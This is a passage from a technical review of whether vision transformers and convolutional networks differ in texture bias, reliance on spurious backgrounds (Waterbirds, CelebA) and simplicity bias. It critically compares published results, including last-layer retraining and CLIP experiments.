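A high score in the local-shape column means that a network does not rely on shape, or at least that it can do without the arrangement of parts and classify an image from texture, colour and small fragments. People do this best. Swin comes near the top on images with shuffled tiles, but Swin models have the lowest cue-conflict accuracies among the transformers that Pinto and colleagues tested. A network that is good at using texture when nothing else is left might well follow texture when it conflicts with shape.

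CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, comes closest to the human scores. It is the same size as the plain ViT, so the 12-point difference in the local-shape column again comes from training. The subject matter of the pictures also affects which cues a network uses. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial images, the networks depended heavily on texture, and on most of the medical datasets they depended on colour. Texture is a sensible cue for a network to learn from aerial images, since a farmed field has no characteristic outline.

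### Recognising objects from their silhouettes

In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and their colleagues at New York University tested whether networks can recognise objects from global shape alone. They compared people with more than 200 networks of varied design and training. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third set filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline.

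None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. The networks did worse than the people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. One of the main objections to the cue-conflict test does not apply here, because a black silhouette contains no competing texture. However, few training photographs look like black silhouettes, so some of the shortfall may come from the unfamiliarity of the images and have little to do with shape.

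Neither Südostschweiz nor Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, gives separate scores for transformers and convolutional networks. If all 200 networks fell short of people, self-attention hasn't been enough to match human performance, but transformers could still do much better or much worse than convolutional networks.

Voss calls the problem structural and says that more data or larger models won't solve it, but the same article later attributes it to training on large sets of photographs in which texture and label are correlated. The second explanation fits the evidence better. A weakness common to 200 different designs probably comes from something they share, and many image classifiers learn from similar collections of photographs. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) supports this explanation by describing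 networks that became shape-based after training modelled on how human vision develops. The study compares them with children aged four to six, who rely on shape in 88% of their decisions.

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper, argues by contrast that texture bias comes from the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information from input to output without loops. On this view, more data and augmentation won't remove the bias, and only architectures that combine information from the whole picture will.

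However, three of the four transformers that Pinto and colleagues tested don't clearly beat convolutional networks on cue-conflict pictures, which suggests that global integration isn't enough. The *iScience* result is consistent with a more modest version of Kayyam's claim, that convolutional networks don't use whole outlines as people do. So far, transformers don't seem to either.

### Whether texture and background are simple features

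Pinto and colleagues relate texture bias and background bias to simplicity bias. Their typical spurious features include background colour, textures, and any simple pattern that correlates with the label in training but not in testing. None of the studies above measured the complexity of the textures or backgrounds in its images, so the link to simplicity is based on intuition.

Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of linear pieces in a decision boundary, and by that definition some texture and background cues are simpler than others. The average greenness of a picture is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so a single linear boundary can separate grass from sand. Stripes are harder to detect this way. A linear stripe detector would multiply the picture by a fixed pattern of light and dark stripes (1 for light, −1 for dark) and add up the products.

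- An animal whose stripes line up with the pattern gives a large positive sum.
- An animal with the same stripes shifted by half a period gives a large negative sum.
- A plain animal gives a sum near 0.

The striped animals lie on both sides of the plain ones, as in a 3-slab, so a classifier needs two cuts to separate them. By this measure, even a basic texture is more complex than a background colour, which can be as simple as a linear block.

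Texture may nonetheless be easy for an image classifier to learn. A single convolutional layer can slide a small striped filter across the picture, set the negative values to zero and average what remains. The result is high for stripes in any position and near zero for a plain surface. A ViT could do much the same within its patches. Texture is therefore highly available in Hermann and colleagues' sense, even though it is nonlinear in the pixels. It also fills many more pixels than an object's boundary, as Quanta Magazine notes, which should make it even more available.

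Texture is not clearly simpler than shape when simplicity is measured by patch sensitivity. Fur that covers forty patches still looks like fur after noise corrupts one of them, but a rule that uses a whole outline might be just as insensitive to that noise.

The boundary between texture and shape is blurred. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, in the Quanta Magazine article, describes texture as shape at a fine scale. The shuffling experiment supports this view, because whether the basic ResNet-50 appears to need shape depends on whether the tiles are 75 or 37 pixels wide. A scale from fine to coarse detail may describe the results better than two separate features, and neither end is obviously simpler.

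Texture often belongs to the object, so it isn't reliably spurious either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that texture could in principle be enough to classify ImageNet. If so, training would do little to make a network learn outlines as well, and a network that ignored them would resemble those that ignored the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. This would be simplicity bias only if outlines were more complex than texture.

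Backgrounds are spurious by definition, but they vary widely in complexity. A meadow is mostly one colour, while a kitchen contains many objects and may be as hard to recognise as the kettle in the foreground. The ImageNet-9 gap does not distinguish between the two kinds of background. A gap of 4 points therefore shows that a network uses spurious features to some extent, but not whether it uses them because they are simple.

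## Training data in which a spurious feature is usually right

In the Waterbirds dataset, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and researchers know which pictures are the exceptions. This places it between MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit always matches the label, and ordinary photographs, where nobody knows exactly how often the background matches the label.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

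Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 by pasting birds from one set of photographs onto landscapes from another. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups.

| Group | Training pictures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |

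A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of these pictures correctly but get every picture in the two mismatched groups wrong. Average accuracy can hide this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. For example, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 that had an average accuracy of 98.1% but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%.

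CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is the other common test. The label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, but the two main comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks use different hair colours. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) uses grey hair, and about 80% of the grey-haired people in its training set are men. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses blond hair. In its training set, 94% of the blond people are women, and the 1,387 pictures of blond men make up 1% of the total.

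Scores from the two tasks can't be compared because the blond task is much harder. ViT-B/16 reaches 94.1% worst-group accuracy on grey hair, while the best ordinarily trained network in the blond study reaches 51%.

### The case for transformers

Ghosal, Ming and Li fine-tuned ViT and BiT networks, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, on Waterbirds. ViT-B/16 reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.5% for the best BiT, which has more than twice as many weights. On the grey-hair task, the same two networks scored 94.1% and 89.8%.

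They also placed each of 11,788 birds on both a land and a water background. For the birds that a network classified correctly, they measured how often its label stayed the same when the background was swapped. ViT-B/16 kept the same label for 93.9% of these birds and the best BiT for 92.9%. This gap is much smaller than the nine-point gap in worst-group accuracy, possibly because the measure covers all birds and excludes those the network initially misclassified.

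With pre-training on ImageNet-1k, the order reversed. The convolutional network BiT-R101×1 scored 64.9%, compared with 44.6% for DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B/16. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks after large-scale pre-training and less robust without it.

The results change in the journal version (Ghosal and Li, 2023), which has the same title. It replaces DeiT with DeiT-III, a later training recipe for the same kind of transformer, and adds Swin and ConvNeXt. The table combines numbers from both versions.

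| Network | Family | Pre-trained on ImageNet-1k (%) | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-B / ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 44.6 | 89.3 |
| DeiT-III-B | Transformer | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| DeiT-III-S | Transformer | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 50.7 | 78.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 63.2 | 69.6 |
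| BiT-R50×3 | Convolutional | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| BiT-R101×1 | Convolutional | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| BiT-R50×1 | Convolutional | 63.5 | 75.1 |

The reversal no longer holds, because DeiT-III-B, pre-trained on the same dataset as DeiT-B, scores 25 points higher and beats every convolutional network in the column. The low score in the preprint seems to have come largely from DeiT's training recipe.

After ImageNet-21k pre-training, the transformers still lead, at least among the larger models. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-III-B beat ConvNeXt-B, which is about the same size, by 6 to 13 points. But the journal version's abstract no longer says that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. It says only that greater size and more pre-training data make transformers more robust.

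Fine-tuning settings can produce differences as large as these. With their default settings, Ghosal and Li found almost the same worst-group accuracy for two networks of similar size, the transformer DeiT-III-S (76.2%) and the convolutional BiT-R50×1 (75.1%). When they added CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, DeiT-III-S rose slightly to 77.6% and BiT-R50×1 fell to 40.8%. A study that used only CutMix would have found a 36.8-point advantage for the transformer. RandAugment, another augmentation, improved both networks, to 81.2% and 78.7%.

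In the preprint, ViT-B/16 was also fine-tuned for longer than the BiT networks, with 2,000 steps instead of 500 at the same batch size. For ViT-S/16, average accuracy levelled off after about 30 epochs, but accuracy on the mismatched groups kept improving until about epoch 50. The BiT networks stopped at roughly epoch 53, so they may have had enough training, but nobody checked whether more would have improved their accuracy on the mismatched groups.

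### Where the transformers' advantage might come from

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the ViT's advantage to better generalisation from the few training pictures in which the bird and background don't match. As they removed pictures of waterbirds on land from the training set, worst-group accuracy fell for both ViT-S/16 and BiT-R50×1. BiT's accuracy fell faster and was close to chance once 90% of those pictures were gone.

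Ghosal and Li shrank the whole training set instead, keeping the proportions. With 480 pictures, only five of them waterbirds on land, the three DeiT-III networks scored between 54.9% and 60.6% and the three BiT networks between 49.3% and 53.4%. The transformers still did better, but both families had lost most of their robustness. Without pre-training, both families scored close to zero in the worst group, although they classified every training picture correctly.

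The preprint also tests the role of self-attention. At test time only, the researchers stopped each patch in the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 from attending to patches beyond a set distance, while the class token could still attend to the whole image. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the permitted distance shrank, and at a distance of 2 the network misclassified every image in the smallest group. The researchers concluded that global attention is crucial to robustness.

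This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The network was trained with global attention, so removing it at test time damages the computation whether or not robustness depends on global attention. A fairer test would also restrict attention during training. Swin comes close to such a test because it uses small attention windows. The journal version reports 87.5% for Swin-B and omits the restricted-attention experiment.

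The attention maps are at least consistent with the scores. In ViT-B/16, patches across the picture attend most to the bird's beak, claws and plumage, even when a waterbird is shown on land. The much smaller ViT-Ti/16 attends to the background when it doesn't match the bird, and its worst-group accuracy is only 71.7%.

### Comparisons that find no winner

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, varying architecture and pre-training, and found no qualitative difference between the families. Networks with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy, whether or not they used self-attention. Their ConvNeXt-L reached 88.9%, nearly the same score as ViT-B/16 in the other study.

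ConvNeXt-L nearly tied with ViT-B/16, but it has more than twice as many weights and had also been trained on ImageNet-1k after ImageNet-22k. A convolutional network of ViT-B/16's size might do considerably worse, judging by Ghosal and Li's 76.7% for ConvNeXt-B, though the two studies used different fine-tuning settings. Still, ConvNeXt-L's result shows that a network can reach this level of robustness without self-attention.

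The comparison of 78 networks found no difference, but it could understate what transformers can do, just as a CutMix recipe would understate what BiT can do. Izmailov and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings for every network, taken from earlier work with a ResNet-50. They acknowledge that these settings were poor for some of the ViTs and expect that tuning would help ViTs in particular.

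In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) tried to remove both problems. They compared eight networks with 20 to 30 million weights, all pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, and searched the same grid of fine-tuning settings for each. They averaged the scores over 16 training runs.

| Network | Family | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 52.1 |
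| ConvNeXtV2-T | Convolutional | 51.9 |
| DeiT-III-S | Transformer | 51.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 47.7 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 43.7 |
| Hiera-T | Transformer | 43.6 |
| BiT-S | Convolutional | 42.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.4 |

The best networks from the two families score within 0.2 points of each other. ViT-S and DeiT-III-S have the same architecture, but their scores differ by almost eight points because they were pre-trained differently. Newer networks tend to do better than older ones in both families, so comparing a recent transformer with a ResNet-50 will show an advantage for transformers that would disappear if the ResNet-50 were replaced with a ConvNeXtV2.

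Zhang and colleagues rightly object that the earlier work compared DeiT, which had heavy augmentation in pre-training, with BiT, which did not. Their DeiT-III-S also beats the earlier study's DeiT-S by 4.7 points, which they take as a sign of poor tuning. But they compare against the figure in the earlier study's preprint. Its journal version reports 65.1% for DeiT-III-S, well above the 51.5% that Zhang and colleagues report.

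All their scores are low, probably because their main subject is privacy. Their test for leaks of training data involves networks trained on random halves of the dataset, and each half would contain about 28 images of waterbirds on land. Across the studies, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k scores 34.4%, 68.8% or 74.9% depending on who trained it, so scores from different studies can't be used to rank networks against each other.

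Work from 2026 mostly treats architecture as a detail to check. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that its method, which puts training objects on new backgrounds, gives slightly higher average accuracy with a ViT than with a ResNet-50 but slightly lower worst-group accuracy. When the training set contained no pictures with mismatched objects and backgrounds, the method beat the next-best method by 44.3 points on the ViT, a far larger gap than any between families in a controlled comparison. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* includes ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, but examines patterns within each family and does not assess which family is best.

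*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests a version of CLIP built on ConvNeXt. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with written labels, without any training on the task. Used this way on Waterbirds, the model scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% in the worst group. It had never trained on the dataset's pairings of birds and backgrounds, so any reliance on the background must come from its pre-training.

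### Learning a feature and using it

A network can misclassify a waterbird on land because it never learned to recognise the bird, or because it did learn to but gave the background more weight. Researchers can tell these cases apart with last-layer retraining, but not from worst-group accuracy.

An image classifier's last layer is a simple linear rule. The earlier layers turn a picture x into a list of features z(x), which has 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50, and for two classes the last layer computes

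score = w · z(x) + b

A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". Kirichenko and colleagues change only w and b:

1. Train the whole network on the biased training pictures in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take pictures that the network has not trained on and keep equal numbers from each group. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 pictures in each of its smallest groups, so this gives 532 pictures.
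4. Compute the features of these pictures and fit a new linear classifier to them, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The background no longer predicts the label in the balanced set, so using it doesn't improve the new layer's predictions. The new layer also can't create features, so if it recognises waterbirds on land, the frozen layers must already have supplied the necessary information about the bird.

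In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, this procedure raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 68.8% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 44.0% to 89.4% on the blond-hair task. The network already had features for the bird and the hair but gave them too little weight.

For example, suppose the score is the evidence from the bird plus the evidence from the background, and a land background contributes −1. A clearly visible waterbird contributes 2, for a total of 1, and the network correctly calls it a waterbird. A partly hidden waterbird contributes 0.8, for a total of −0.2, and the network calls it a landbird. If the last layer drops the background term, both answers are right. The example is simple, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

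They also tested the networks on birds against plain grey, without retraining anything.

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary test pictures (%) | Worst group, birds on grey (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The background correlation hardly affects how well the ResNet-50 recognises a bird shown on its own, even in the third row, where the network never saw a mismatched picture. The network in the last row could not have learned any link between birds and backgrounds from its fine-tuning pictures, yet it scores only 75.2% on the ordinary test. Unfamiliar scenery can apparently cause errors too, so when worst-group accuracy is low, not every error in the mismatched group is evidence of a shortcut.

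Special training methods seem to work mainly by changing how the last layer weights features. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss in whichever group is doing worst, reached 90.6% in Izmailov and colleagues' tests. After last-layer retraining, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%.

Changing only the last layer improved accuracy in both families. Retraining that layer raised ConvNeXt-L from 88.9% to 97.2%. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes a different last-layer edit, which raised Ghosal and colleagues' ViT-B/16 from 89.3% to 93.6%. The transformer was therefore also giving the background too much weight.

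The same distinction applies to texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet, which raised the network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%, so most of the difference here lies in the features. Retraining the last layer on a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures also increased the shape bias of a ViT-B/16.

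In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that retraining the last layer helps even on imbalanced data. They found no improvement when the retraining pictures had the same group proportions as the training set, and large gains when the proportions were more even.

Ghosal and Li used linear probing, which trains only the last layer, on the biased Waterbirds pictures. ViT-B/16 and BiT-R50×3 both scored 68.3%, and ViT-S/16 only 35.9%. Ghosal and Li infer that strong pre-trained features don't explain the robustness of transformers. But a last layer trained on biased pictures can rely too heavily on the background even when the bird features are good, so the scores are weak evidence of what the features contain.

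Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Why the neglect is not total here

Shah and colleagues' networks completely ignored the complex features of their synthetic data, but networks trained on Waterbirds still learned good bird features. To find out when each outcome occurs, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet on stacked images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. The top half showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half determined the label.

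When the digit matched the label in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%, in line with the earlier finding. When it matched in 99% or 95% of them, a linear classifier fitted to the network's features identified the image in the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, the classifier still did well if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, and did poorly only if it showed a photograph of a vehicle, the hardest of the three kinds of image.

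So the networks lost much of the core feature only when the simple cue was perfectly predictive and the gap in complexity was large. In Waterbirds the cue is imperfect, and the network keeps making errors on 240 mismatched pictures until it uses the bird or memorises them. Pinto and colleagues tested only the most extreme combination, the perfectly predictive digit with the vehicle. They also did not refit the last layers, so one family could still have kept more information about the vehicle than the other.

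### Birds that the networks already knew

Results on Waterbirds overstate how much a network learns about core features from biased data, because the network learned much of this during pre-training. ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the Waterbirds species. Izmailov and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, skipped training the whole network on Waterbirds, and fitted only a last layer to balanced images. Worst-group accuracy was 94%, compared with 94.3% when they trained the whole network on Waterbirds first. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k reached 88.2% without that training and 91.1% with it.

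These networks had therefore learned the core feature, but they learned most of it from ImageNet labels that had nothing to do with the Waterbirds backgrounds. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, especially after large-scale pre-training. The overlap could also explain why worst-group accuracy jumps from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k in both families, since networks learn more about birds from the larger collection.

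Hill and colleagues note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so differences of a point or two between very accurate networks may mean little.

Other datasets require more learning beyond pretraining. On the blond-hair task, the best frozen network reached 88.3% without training on CelebA, and the best trained one reached 92.2%. Satellite images are less like those in ImageNet. In the satellite task, networks identify the type of building or land use, and the groups are world regions. Last-layer retraining raised a ResNet-50's accuracy in the worst region from 31.4% to 41.6%, and the best network, a ConvNeXt-S, reached 50.6%. With unfamiliar images, poor features seem to be a larger part of the problem than poor weighting of those features.

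## How far simplicity bias explains failures under distribution shift

Networks in both families have simplicity bias, and both lose accuracy when the data change. Many researchers treat the bias as a cause of the loss. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), for example, argues that the simple patterns a network has learned may not hold in a new environment. The argument needs three premises:

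1. A network relies on the simplest feature that predicts the label in training.
2. The simplest feature is often one whose link to the label breaks when the data change.
3. The more complex features that the network ignored would have kept predicting the label.

Shah and colleagues' example of white swans and bears fits all three. Suppose half of the training pictures show swans and half show bears, and one bear in 50 is a polar bear. A rule based only on colour classifies 99% of them correctly. On a new set of pictures in which every bear is a polar bear, the same rule labels every animal a swan and is right 50% of the time. A rule based on shape would have classified both animals correctly.

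A rough formula helps to separate the premises. Let u be the share of pictures on which a network follows the simple feature, and let q and r be how often the simple and the complex feature give the right answer after the shift. Then

accuracy after the shift = u × q + (1 − u) × r

A network that always used the complex feature would score r, so the bias lowers accuracy by u × (r − q). In the polar bear example, u = 1, q = 0.5 and r is close to 1, so the bias accounts for the whole loss. If the new pictures were also foggy and shape gave the right answer only 70% of the time, the network would still score 50%, but the bias would account for only 20 of the 49 percentage points lost.

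### Whether networks rely on the simplest feature

The MNIST-CIFAR results support this premise when a simple feature predicts the label perfectly, where u is close to 1. On Waterbirds, where the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, networks also use the bird, so u is well below 1.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (*Evading the Simplicity Bias*, 2021) extended the MNIST-CIFAR test to four blocks per picture: an MNIST digit, a house number from SVHN, a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block predicted the label. They trained 32 small fully connected networks with different starting weights, and all of them used only the MNIST digit. When only one of the other blocks predicted the label, even the best network scored about 50%.

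Simplicity may not be the only reason for this close agreement, because the digit was also the block that this kind of network could use most accurately. When the researchers made only one block informative during training, the same kind of network reached 99.7% accuracy on the digit, 89.7% on the house number, 77.4% on the clothing and 68.7% on the photograph.

### Whether simple features are the ones that break

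Simplicity doesn't make a feature unreliable. A network that sorts vegetables might be trained on pictures from one shop, where the stickers and the crates each predict the label perfectly. In a second shop, neither is related to the type of vegetable.

| Task | Simple feature | Complex feature | Simple feature right in the second shop | Complex feature right in the second shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
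| Tomatoes or cucumbers | Colour of the vegetable | Pattern on the supplier's sticker | 100% | 50% |
| Tomatoes or red peppers | Colour of the crate | Outline of the vegetable | 50% | 100% |

In the first task, simplicity bias protects the network from learning the stickers, much as it protected Marty and colleagues' network from the watermark. The same bias causes the failure in the second task.

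There is still a reason to expect the second kind of case more often when the task is hard. Teney and colleagues argue that a more complex intended rule leaves more room for simpler spurious rules. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proposes a formula for the bias in which a network favours a function f in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of f in bits, while the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. About a million rules are then simpler than a 20-bit rule. If a 10-bit background rule and a 20-bit shape rule both fit the training pictures, the formula favours the background rule by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. However, most short rules don't fit the training pictures, and the formula doesn't estimate how many of those that do are spurious.

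Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, tested the premise directly. They count a feature as simple if a model much smaller than the usual one for the task can learn it well. For each dataset, they trained a small model to predict the core feature and, separately, the spurious one. In one dataset, Colored-MNIST, the digits are red or green, and the network has to tell digits below 5 from the rest.

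| Dataset | Small model | Accuracy on the core feature (%) | Accuracy on the spurious feature (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored-MNIST | Linear | 86.6 (digit) | 100 (colour) |
| Waterbirds | Shallow convolutional network | 60.4 (bird) | 78.4 |
| CelebA | Shallow convolutional network | 84.3 (hair colour) | 88.3 (gender) |

The spurious feature is clearly simpler in the first two datasets. Larger models reached about 96% on the digits and the birds, so the core features were learnable. The small models also followed the spurious feature when trained on the actual task. The linear model scored 10.7% on test pictures whose colour matched the label 10% of the time.

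The core and spurious features in CelebA are about equally simple, yet ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of only 47.2% there, compared with 72.6% on Waterbirds. A network can evidently rely on a spurious feature that is hardly simpler than the core one. The scarcity of blond men in the training set may matter more here than simplicity.

These datasets also can't show how often spurious features in general are simple. Researchers built or chose many of the datasets because networks fail on them, which probably favours spurious features that are easy for networks to learn. And a feature that is hard for a shallow network to learn may be easy for a network that learned to recognise hundreds of bird species in pre-training.

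### Whether the ignored features would have worked

On Waterbirds and similar datasets, last-layer retraining showed that networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight.

Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, hypothesise that the underweighting occurs because a network learns the simple feature many times over and the complex feature only a few times. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell the digit 1, on a reddish background, from the digit 5, on a greenish one. Of the 32 units in its last hidden layer, 26 had a correlation above 90% with colour and 4 had a correlation above 90% with shape.

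The last layer then gives the copied feature more influence. Gradient training tends towards the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still puts every training example a fixed distance on the correct side. Spreading a given total weight over many copies makes this sum smaller, which favours the copied feature. In Addepalli and colleagues' example, two equally good features each average 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the network holds d copies of the first and one of the second. Every weight then equals 2/(d + 1).

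With nine copies of colour and one of shape, each weight is 0.2, so colour has a total weight of 1.8 and shape 0.2. When colour indicates the wrong class and shape the right one, the typical score is −1.8 + 0.2 = −1.6, so the network misclassifies the input. With one copy of each, both weights would be 1 and the two features would cancel out.

To test whether the last layer's weighting of features contributed to the failure, Addepalli and colleagues retrained only that layer, with a penalty for outputs from which the 32 features could not all be reconstructed. Accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 59.1% to 64.9%. The numbers of colour and shape features stayed the same, so the original weighting must have caused part of the failure. Most of the failure remained, either because the new weights were still far from ideal or because four shape features were not enough.

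*Complexity Matters* (2024) describes a similar division, with core and spurious features in separate groups of units. According to the paper, last-layer retraining helps because it puts less weight on the spurious group.

Networks don't always learn the complex feature, so it can't always be recovered. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones, where noise means the part of the label that a feature can't account for. In the paper's experiments, training improved the accuracy available from last-layer retraining when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and reduced it when the core feature was noisier. This limits the argument from simplicity bias, because a core feature that predicts the label poorly in training may also predict it poorly after the shift. In that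 case, r in the formula would be low and the bias would do little harm.

### Changing the strength of the bias in CLIP models

A more direct way to test the argument is to strengthen or weaken the bias in one network and measure how its accuracy changes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* does this for three CLIP models: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16.

The study measures simplicity by frequency. Low frequencies in a picture are gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies are fine detail. The researchers split pictures into low, middle and high bands with a Fourier transform. They then took two pictures from different classes and changed one band of the first picture step by step into the same band of the second, leaving the other bands alone. Let z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on be the network's scores for a class along the way.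 For a band k,

sensitivity(k) = average over pairs of (sum of |z₍q+1₎ − z₍q₎|) / (distance between the two pictures in band k)

simplicity bias = sensitivity(low) / sensitivity(high)

An older measure adds up how much the output changes as the whole image changes. It doesn't separate a complex function from a simple one with large outputs, and it barely changed when the researchers adjusted the networks. For ResNet-50 it stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while the new ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

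The researchers adjusted the bias in the ResNets by replacing the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a version whose smoothness they could set. A smoother function strengthens the bias. In the ViT, they multiplied the normalisation layers' weights by a constant, and a smaller constant strengthens the bias. They then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on altered or newly collected pictures of the same classes. The table compares each unmodified network with the version that had the best average over CIFAR-10 and the two newly collected sets.

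| Measure | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity bias (ratio) | 1.59 → 2.39 | 0.57 → 0.85 | 3.18 → 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected pictures (%) | 90.2 → 92.3 | 91.6 → 92.3 | 93.9 → 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2, newly collected pictures (%) | 86.0 → 87.2 | 86.9 → 88.7 | 89.1 → 89.3 |
| Nine corruptions from CIFAR-10-C (%) | 79.7 → 78.6 | 84.2 → 83.7 | 91.4 → 90.5 |
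| PGD, a standard adversarial attack (%) | 41.2 → 26.6 | 33.9 → 22.7 | 21.7 → 17.3 |

A stronger simplicity bias slightly raised accuracy on the newly collected pictures and greatly lowered it under attack. On corrupted pictures, a smaller increase in the bias raised both ResNets' accuracy by about 1.5 points, but the ViT did best unmodified. Weakening the bias in the ViT raised its accuracy under attack from 21.7% to as much as 32.5%.

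Some of the gains on new pictures are tiny. The published scores on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are all multiples of 0.05 points, which is consistent with test sets of 2,000 pictures. At that size, the ViT's gain on CIFAR-10.2 amounts to four more pictures classified correctly. Both ResNets also improved on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, so part of their gain may have nothing to do with distribution shift.

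The results on iWildCam, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, are less consistent. The study reports a relative improvement of 4.8% for ResNet-50, but that figure averages in-distribution and OOD scores. At the setting reported as best, the in-distribution score rose from 42.5 to 46.2 and the OOD score fell from 27.4 to 27.0. ResNet-101's OOD score rose from 27.5 to 30.9. The ViT's OOD score rose from 24.7 to 26.6 both when the researchers strengthened the bias and when they weakened it, so the direction of the change in bias can't explain the gain.

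The CIFAR results only appear to contradict the argument that simplicity bias causes failures under shift, because CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 imitate the original test set and neither breaks a known spurious correlation. When the simple features keep working, q stays high and preferring them does little harm. It may even help by keeping the network from using unreliable fine detail.

A feature's frequency also doesn't determine whether it is spurious. A green meadow is mostly low-frequency and an animal's fur is mostly high-frequency, so a stronger bias by this measure might make a network rely less on texture and more on background. The study doesn't test either effect.

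Among these networks, a stronger simplicity bias doesn't consistently go with greater robustness. The ViT has the strongest bias and the best accuracy on the three sets of new and corrupted pictures. But ResNet-101 has a much weaker bias than ResNet-50 after fine-tuning, and it is more accurate than ResNet-50 on all three sets.

### Remedies as tests of the causal claim

If simplicity bias causes failures under distribution shift, a method that makes networks use more complex features should reduce those failures. Testing this requires a method that reduces the bias, but Shah and colleagues found that two popular methods leave it in place.

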